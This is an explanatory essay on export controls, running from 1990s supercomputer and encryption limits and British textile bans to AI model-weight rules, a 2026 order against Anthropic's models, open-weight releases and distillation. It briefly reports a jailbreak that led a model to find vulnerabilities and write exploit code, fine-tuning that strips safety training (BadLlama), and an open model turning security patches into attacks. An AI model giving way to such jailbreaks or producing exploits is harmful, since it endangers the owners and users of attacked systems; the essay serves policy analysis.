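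The official reasons for changing the limits became formulaic. In March 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security) issued *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which revised them "to reflect continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". It used the same words that October in another rule with the same title, and varied them slightly in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

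Over the whole period the limit doubled about every thirteen months on average, but it stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in five increases over two and a half years. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. That was thirty to sixty times the official rating that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

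### When a threshold can work

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the Stanford study, and officials relied on it when they set the 1996 limits. Goodman and colleagues argued that a control on fast computers requires three conditions: some problem that matters to national security must require a fast computer, some country of concern must have the scientists and armed forces to use the answer, and governments and manufacturers must be able to keep track of the computers being controlled.

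The last condition sets a minimum for any sensible threshold, which Goodman and colleagues called the lower bound of controllability. They defined it as the speed of the fastest machine that nobody can keep track of, or of the fastest machine that countries of concern already have from suppliers outside the control, whichever is greater. Below this bound, products are too common, cheap or easy to combine for a control to work, so a limit set there burdens exporters and stops hardly anyone.

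The first condition sets a ceiling at the lowest speed above the floor that makes an important military application possible, since a higher limit would release the computers the application needs. This is the speed of the least powerful machine that could do the job, which may be much slower than the one engineers actually use. The design of the F-22 fighter, for instance, didn't strictly require a supercomputer. The minimum also tends to fall as programmers find better methods, much as algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given AI capability.

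Deciding whether a machine is uncontrollable takes some judgement. Goodman and colleagues considered its size and age, the price of the cheapest version, the number sold, whether dealers sold it, and how easily owners could upgrade it. One of their main examples for mid-1995 was the Challenge series from the American company Silicon Graphics, at the top of the workstation market. In 1994 the PowerChallenge version cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could order a small configuration below the export limit, then add processor boards without the manufacturer's help.

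Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand Challenge cabinets, many through dealers. The company was confident it still knew where nearly all of them were, but it couldn't know how many processors each now contained. Goodman and colleagues therefore counted such machines at their full potential speed, which gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, about three times the legal limit at the time.

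They assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after launch, once enough units have sold and a second-hand market has formed, so they could forecast the floor from machines that were new in 1995. They expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

To find the ceiling, they reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed some of the people who ran them. One group of research and development applications needed at least roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations applications, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000.

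In mid-1995, a government could have set the limit anywhere between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS and kept both groups of applications under control. By 1997 the floor had reached 7,500, so a government could no longer have controlled the least demanding applications in the first group. If the floor kept rising at a steady rate, it passed 10,000 in about 1998, and applications in the second group began to escape control too.

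The follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had plenty of military applications, but it had become hard to find ones that were extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that a workable control would seriously hold back.

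### How small machines overtook the limit

The process began with mass-market processors. By 1995 a single-processor workstation could match a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s. Developing and manufacturing a new processor cost billions of dollars, and only personal computers and workstations sold in large enough numbers to pay for it. Supercomputer manufacturers therefore began to build their machines from workstation processors, so computers above and below the export limit used the same chips.

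The small machines also became too numerous to track. Companies told Goodman and colleagues that tracking became difficult at between 200 and several thousand units. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, though the machine later went back to the United States. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 visits to check on exported computers, although some of those machines were by then too slow to need a licence.

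Users could also link ordinary computers into a cluster to work on a single problem. By 1995 the parts were sold openly and some of the software was free on the internet. But the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, in both the amount of data they carried and the time each message took. Clusters did well at tasks such as image analysis, where each computer can work alone for long periods, but badly at weather prediction, where the processors have to keep exchanging results. Goodman and colleagues therefore left clusters out of their lower bound.

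*Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), called the control system ineffective because clusters made from readily available parts rated up to 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit was 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and manage the data by hand.

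Foreign suppliers appeared as well, sometimes because of the controls. In 1986 India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by the restrictions and the high price of foreign machines, built their own from Western microprocessors. Their Param 8600 used 64 processors and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. Param computers went to customers in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom.

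Foreign supercomputers seem to have mattered less than cheap American machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated the overseas market and that Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar export controls. Of the five foreign competitors it identified, only a German company was known to have sold to third-tier countries, though one Japanese company didn't supply usable data. Goodman and colleagues had already found that Western workstation-class machines were faster than most, if not all, computers designed in Russia, China and India.

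As the floor rose past the legal limit, officials could either raise the limit or keep enforcing one that a determined buyer could get around. In 2006 they also changed what they measured. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS, which had overstated the value of cheap processors compared with vector processors, a specialised kind that applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. The new measure was

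adjusted peak performance = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

R is each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The bureau set the new limit at 0.75, partly because China already had clusters of commodity machines on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

The new rule mostly ignored the combined processing power of clusters. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a cluster on an ordinary network such as Ethernet gets the score of its fastest single computer, however many computers it contains. A server with four processors running at 2.6 gigahertz scores about 0.006, and 256 of those servers connected by Ethernet get the same score. The same 1,024 processors in a Cray with its own special network score about 1.6, more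 than twice the limit. In effect, the government had stopped trying to control processing power in general and was trying to control the machines with the best connections between processors.

### Did the market force every rise?

Officials usually justified raising the limit by saying they couldn't control the spread of the technology. GAO doubted that they had shown this, and in 1998 it criticised the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues for offering no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had argued that tracking the machines would cost too much, but they hadn't estimated the cost. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, anything below 4,000 was already uncontrollable.

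GAO also asked government agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer past the limit, and they provided no evidence that one had. This is weak support for the controls, because the government had poor means of detecting such upgrades. China didn't allow inspections until 1998, and an inspection showed where a computer was but not how its owner used it.

A 1997 law required the president to justify each new limit to Congress by addressing the availability of comparable computers abroad, all their military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. To justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, President George W. Bush told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server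 by May. The others had no plans to introduce one that year, or no plans to make one at all, because they saw too little software and demand for such servers.

The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department hadn't done a formal study of foreign availability to check it. Demand for such fast machines was small. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs.

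GAO's evidence suggests that the last rise in the limit came before the market required it. The State Department replied that clusters had already made effective control impossible. In response, GAO cited a Defense Department analysis which found that a cluster couldn't do everything a single powerful computer could. This is compatible with GAO's own verdict of 2000, despite the apparent conflict, because people could use clusters to get around the limit for some problems, but clusters handled others badly enough that a supercomputer was still worth having.

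### The comparison with AI chips

The present controls have the same main weaknesses as the old ones. They rely on a fixed threshold of theoretical speed, and buyers can still combine weaker parts.

The biggest difference between the 1990s controls and the current ones is that the United States then restricted finished computers but let the processors inside them go almost anywhere. Engineers in India, China and Russia could therefore build machines with the same Intel chips as their American competitors. Nearly all the leading microprocessors were American designs even then, but withholding them would have been impractical because they also went into personal computers and workstations, which together sold for about $100 billion a year. The current rules cover the processors themselves, and the best AI chips are a separate product from the chips in home computers. A Chinese company that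 wants to build a cluster has to get controlled chips, find domestic ones or use a larger number of weaker ones.

Training a large AI model is closer to weather prediction than to image analysis, because the processors have to exchange results constantly and slow connections leave them waiting. This probably makes clustering weaker chips a less complete way around export limits than it was for many users in 2000, but it is still possible. The 2006 guide already treated InfiniBand, a fast network now common in AI data centres, as an ordinary industry standard, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s despite their slower links.

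By the Stanford study's criteria, a single AI chip is harder to control than a Challenge cabinet. AI chips are smaller and far more numerous, and smugglers do move them through other countries. But each chip matters less. GAO treated the illegal sale of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory as a serious breach, whereas 17 AI chips would be of little use to a company trying to train a frontier model. To get enough chips, a smuggler has to make thousands of small shipments or move very large ones.

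The demand for computing has also changed. Most military applications in the 1990s were fixed tasks, and export controls no longer served a purpose for a task once an uncontrollable computer could do it. Goodman and colleagues warned that the case for controls might fail if no new applications with very high requirements emerged. Frontier AI is such an application, and its developers keep using more compute for training. Uncontrolled chips can therefore get faster for a long time without giving a follower enough compute to match the largest training runs. The compute needed to match an existing model, however, falls each year while uncontrolled chips improve, as it did for the weather forecasts and missile defences of 1995.

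## Controls on knowledge and software: textile machines, encryption and AI models

Knowledge and software are harder to withhold than chips because one copy may be enough. A skilled worker can train others, and anyone who has a program can duplicate it almost for free. If customs officers seize nine out of every ten smuggled chips, however, the buyer gets only a tenth of its order, which may be too few to be useful.

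Suppose that n people independently try to take a secret abroad, and that officials catch each of them with probability p. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − pⁿ.

If officials catch 90% of attempts to smuggle out a secret, the chance that it escapes is 10% after one attempt, 88% after twenty and 99.5% after fifty. A control that would work very well for chips therefore fails almost completely for anything people can copy.

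Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A follower may have a perfect drawing of a machine and still not be able to make it run. The formula leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that a single copy gives the follower everything it needs.

### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

In the eighteenth century Britain led the world in making cloth by machine, and Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them in the country. A law of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers. Artisans who went abroad and ignored an official warning to return could lose their property and status as British subjects. In 1750 Parliament raised the penalty for recruiters to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited, and banned exports of tools used in the wool and silk trades. It added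 cotton and linen tools to the ban in 1774, and machines, models and plans in 1781.

In *Damming the Flood* (1977), a study of how the government enforced these laws, the historian David Jeremy found that they did little to stop people who were determined to leave. Customs officers could find machines more easily than they could tell what a passenger knew. In 1787 Tench Coxe, an American promoter of manufacturing, paid an agent to obtain models of the cotton machines of Richard Arkwright, the leading British inventor in the industry, but British officials seized them before they left the country.

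Samuel Slater succeeded two years later without taking any machines or drawings with him. He had spent more than six years as an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's partner, and had learned how the machines worked and how to manage a mill. He sailed for New York in 1789, posing as a farm labourer, and soon wrote to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant who had bought American copies of British spinning machines and couldn't get them to work properly. Slater judged the copies useless and built new machines from memory. They began spinning cotton by water power in December 1790.

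A local woodworker, Sylvanus Brown, and a family of ironworkers, the Wilkinsons, made the parts for Slater's machines, and Moses Brown's firm supplied the money. Even with this help, the carding machine, which combs cotton before spinning, failed at first. According to George White's *Memoir of Samuel Slater* (1836), the cotton kept rolling up until somebody worked out that the wire teeth stood at the wrong angle.

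Jeremy's *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution* (1981) traces how textile methods crossed the Atlantic and finds that skilled people carried them much more effectively than drawings or machines did. But many emigrants struggled, often because they knew one machine and lacked the supporting skills. A mill needed people who could make accurate metal parts, prepare the raw cotton, repair breakdowns and organise the work. The Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures, which Alexander Hamilton promoted, hired several British artisans for its works in New Jersey but gave up manufacturing in 1796, both because it lacked skilled workers and because some of its directors had lost heavily in a financial panic.

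Arkwright's first water-powered mill had opened in 1771, so the United States was about 19 years behind when Slater's machines started. The bans can't account for all of that delay, because the cotton ban began only in 1774, the two countries were at war for part of the period, and the Americans would have lacked experienced mechanics anyway. Power weaving, the next big step, reached the United States faster. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, studied British power looms during a visit that ended in 1812, and had one working in Massachusetts by 1814 with the help of a mechanic, Paul Moody. That was about eleven years after William Horrocks patented the first of the looms that made power weaving practical in Britain.

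The need for tacit knowledge slowed the first American copy of British textile machinery far more than later ones. Lowell needed less help from British emigrants because American workshops by then had their own mechanics. Some of Slater's workers had left to start other mills, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin counted 62 American cotton mills in operation at the end of 1809.

The bans also hurt Britain's machine makers, who lost foreign customers and faced competition from some of the emigrants. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building wool machinery in what is now Belgium around 1799, and his son's works at Seraing grew into one of Europe's largest engineering firms. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1824 that no law could keep a determined artisan in the country. It also found that the law was keeping many artisans abroad, because they wrongly believed they would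 be punished if they came home.

Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824. It kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843, although the Board of Trade granted licences for some of them from 1825. Keeping the machine ban longer made some sense, since officers could at least find a machine, but the people who could build one were now free to leave.

### Encryption in the 1990s

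Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep reading them. Until the end of 1996 the government classified most encryption software as a munition.

The main limit was on key length. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, and an eavesdropper can try them all. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry on a quick route for exporting programs with keys of up to 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From the end of 1996 companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would give the authorities a way to obtain users' keys.

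Falling computing costs undermined this limit, as they had the limit on computers, but here by making the permitted products unsafe. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

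The 56-bit limit did not last much longer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, revealed a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to break the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's own 56-bit cipher. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to test every possible key in a little over nine days, and it found the correct one in 56 hours. Two months later the Clinton administration said it would allow 56-bit exports without requiring exporters to promise key recovery.

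Foreign companies and governments that wanted strong encryption could get it without buying American products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of the products used strong ciphers. The count doesn't measure the products' quality or how many people used them.

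American software also went abroad without permission. Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules treated printed material differently from electronic files. In 1994 the State Department let a textbook, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, leave the country freely but refused to do the same for a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. PGP's publisher took advantage of this difference in 1997 by printing the source code of a new version as a set of books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

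That distinction was difficult to defend in court. Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in May 1999. The appeal court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it set no binding precedent. In April 2000 a different appeal court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

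By then the government had largely given up on restricting encryption exports. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. That October it chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as the new national standard, replacing the broken one.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption very little for a foreign government or a careful criminal. For ordinary users the delay was closer to eight years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software and the exported versions were weak. The US National Research Council recommended relaxing the rules in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), but accepted that they had helped to delay the spread of strong encryption. The NSA cared about that delay because much of the traffic it collected came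 from people who had taken no special precautions.

Export controls on encryption forced American companies to make a weak version of their software for export and a strong one for home, or sell the weak one to everybody. Lotus gave the international edition of its Notes software a 64-bit key but let the NSA recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search for only the other 40. Such weakened products gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

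Some of the damage appeared only in 2015, fifteen years after the United States relaxed the controls. The export rules had also set a 512-bit limit on the keys that browsers and websites used to set up a secure connection. Many servers still supported these weak keys, so Americans were exposed to a weakness that the rules had required only for foreigners. In an attack called FREAK, someone sitting between a browser and a website could make the server offer a weak key, which faulty browsers accepted. Researchers could break such a key in several hours for about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's website was among those vulnerable. Two months later, Adrian and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) and found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were open to it.

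### The 2025 rule on model weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training. The weights are a computer file, so anyone who obtains them can copy them as easily as PGP. They also contain far more of the required skill than a drawing of a spinning machine did. Running the model requires suitable chips and some engineering ability, but not knowledge of how its developer trained it.

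Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as the first US export control on model weights. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that better models could help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, whose developers do not release them. The entry applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level of GPT-4's generation according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. It also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips, and compressed or further-trained versions of any covered model. Companies from close US allies could receive the weights without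 a licence if they stored them in a secure facility. Cloud providers had to watch for customers from other countries who were training such a model and might take it abroad.

The rule exempted open-weight models. Requiring a licence for a file already on the public internet would achieve nothing, and US export rules generally do not cover published software. The bureau also decided not to control closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. This threshold was much like the floor that the Stanford study had recommended for computers, except that it would rise whenever a more powerful open model was released, and the rule did not restrict such releases.

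CSIS pointed out that the rule might lead some developers to give their models to everyone, including China. The control would apply if a company outside the group of close allies trained a large model on American chips and kept the weights private, but not if it published them.

The rule was never tested because the Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May 2025 (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026), two days before companies had to comply. The unused entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

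### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong protections against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to selected partners who were using it to defend computer systems. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

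Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone that day. Its other models remained available.

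According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, Commerce issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The order did not rely on the abandoned 2025 rule. The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of that concern.

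A report by Amazon researchers seems to have prompted the letter. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings. If they are right, though, China already had the capabilities that the report demonstrated, so the order withheld none of them.

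The government's case was broader than that one report. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears about Chinese access to Mythos, although it was unclear which organisation had gained access or how. China could use such a model for attacks and also train its own models on the model's answers. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. He denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the administration. Officials called export controls a "last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, according to an account that IAPP relayed.

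Some of this is persuasive. A company that serves a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own computers, so a government can cut off access in an evening. Governments couldn't do that with Slater's knowledge of textile machines or with copies of PGP. Anthropic itself says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If officials feared that someone would soon find a more serious jailbreak, a short interruption could seem worthwhile, since they could restore access later but couldn't undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who criticize the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, accept that a model as capable as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed.

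An export control was still poorly suited to this problem. It restricts users by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have let every US citizen keep using the model with the suspect safeguard, while locking out the company's foreign engineers who were supposed to fix it. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a question over the internet. As Tech Policy Press noted, the law developed around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, and here the model stays where it is.

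The process also drew criticism. In a letter, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked Commerce for the factual basis of its finding about military intelligence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models after outside testing, with protections against arbitrary decisions. A Lawfare article contrasted that proposal with what it called a "standardless export letter".

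### GLM-5.2 and the reversal

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the company advertised it as a model without borders that any business could download and run on its own machines. They describe the release as a response to the order. The marketing may have been, but the substitute itself was already close to ready, because the order came at 5:21 on Friday afternoon in Washington, which was early Saturday morning in Beijing, and a model cannot be trained in a few hours.

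GLM-5.2 may not have been downloadable that day, either. Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* says that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June, with a promise to publish the weights the following week. By 28 June anyone could download it, according to Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026). The same article reported two security evaluations in which GLM-5.2 matched or came close to leading American models at the kind of cyber work that prompted the order. That makes it a reasonable substitute for the capabilities the jailbreak had exposed in Fable 5, though probably not for Mythos 5 at full strength.

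On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the order, ending controls that had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, DW reported. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Its engineers trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The order led to these changes, but the government might have got much of this without switching the models off, since Anthropic was already working with federal testers before the launch.

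Foreign rivals lost little from 18 days without Fable 5, since Anthropic's next-best model stayed on sale. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and the order mainly took it away from defenders. Losing it stunted allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order also came during a US programme to sell packages of American chips, software and models to friendly countries, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) observed.

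Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the lasting damage is to trust. A foreign government that has seen a model become unavailable overnight has good reason to want one it can keep. They point to Sakana, a Japanese company that promoted a new model as free from the risk of export controls, and the American contractor Palantir, which urged customers to use open-weight models. These are sales pitches, and they don't show how many customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that period came before the order, so the order can't have caused most of the rise.

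They also call this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. The 2025 rule was issued earlier, but the June order was the first that a company had to obey. Neither restricted open-weight models, and the voluntary system for reviewing new models that the White House settled in August 2026 apparently does not either. The government did not publish the system's details, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the government may want American companies to release more open models to compete with the Chinese ones.

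## Open-weight models and distillation

American controls on AI models have so far exempted open-weight ones, some of which are close to the frontier. A follower that wants its own model can avoid much of the development cost by training it on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

### What an open-weight release includes

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and enough code and technical detail to run them, but usually withholds the training data and the full training method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none that described its data as fully as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name for them than "open source".

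With suitable hardware, a user can run the model without an account, and the developer can't see the requests or refuse them. The user can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. Hu and colleagues made this much cheaper with a method they described in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

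W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. B might have just 8 columns and A 8 rows, which leaves 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the model kept its general abilities.

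Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. If Z.ai deleted its GLM-5.3 model from every download page, other people would still have their copies. This matters when someone discovers a dangerous use after release. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. After such a discovery, a developer can only hold back its next model.

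Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. According to Mozilla, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's widely used index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly tied with OpenAI's Sol on a test of computer terminal work (88.3 against 88.8) and led a ranking for building web pages, but was well behind Fable 5 on professional office work. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and its Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters. The other main families are Z.ai's GLM series and Alibaba's Qwen, though Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024.

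American developers publish weights too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and a larger version in August 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the Olmo series. But companies can change their release policies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open models "the path forward" in 2024, but the company later backed away from them and then promised to release some "eventually". Baidu moved towards openness, releasing an open model after DeepSeek's success. A follower can keep using any model it has downloaded, but it depends on other companies to release newer ones.

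Downloading a model is easier than building a dependable service on it. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Mozilla attributes the gap more to poor tools than to the models.

### Fitting a model onto one graphics card

The largest open models are far too big for a home computer. The memory needed just to hold the weights is

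gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

At 16 bits per parameter, the larger version of DeepSeek V4 would need 3,200 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would require 23 H200s. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces computation by using only some of the parameters at a time, but the computer still has to keep the idle ones in memory.

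Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available step. Careless rounding damages the model. Frantar and colleagues limited the damage in *GPTQ* (2022) by adjusting the remaining weights as they went to compensate for rounding errors. They compressed a model of 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one processor, with little loss of accuracy.

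Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 32 billion parameters from 64 gigabytes to 16. It then fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with some room left for the text it is processing. Many such cards fall under the exemption for consumer chips, so controls on data-centre processors barely affect this use.

Quantisation alone would leave DeepSeek V4 at 800 gigabytes. To fit a model on a single card, developers also need to make it smaller, usually by distillation. They may also prune a model, removing the parts that contribute least and retraining the rest. The small models are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single processor scored 23 below. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer card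 matched the performance of earlier frontier models within a year.

### Copying published methods

A follower can also train its own model using published methods, and sometimes it needs very little detail. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020, and a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Epoch AI notes that the team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute.

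Language models that reason at length before answering spread in a similar way. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several other laboratories had their own within months. Followers that know an approach works can avoid spending money on approaches that fail.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for the roughly tenfold shortage of compute that some Chinese developers face. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Z.ai and MiniMax also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still have to do their own research despite copying. Leading developers can also learn from their rivals' papers.

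### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They proposed training a small "student" model on the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigned to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For an image of a handwritten 2, the teacher might assign almost all the probability to 2, one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. The student can learn from these probabilities that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

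Numbers that small would hardly affect the training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them. A model first gives each answer i a raw score zᵢ, and then converts the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. At T = 20, the million-to-one ratio between 2 and 3 shrinks to 2 to 1, and the billion-to-one ratio between 2 and 7 to 2.8 to 1. The student then trains to reduce the loss

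L = λT² H(p, q) + (1 − λ) H(y, q₁), where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the high temperature, q₁ is the student's at T = 1, and y is the correct answer. H, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the second set of probabilities fits the first. The first term penalises the student for differing from the teacher, and the second penalises it for getting the answer wrong. λ sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with most of the weight on the first term. T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

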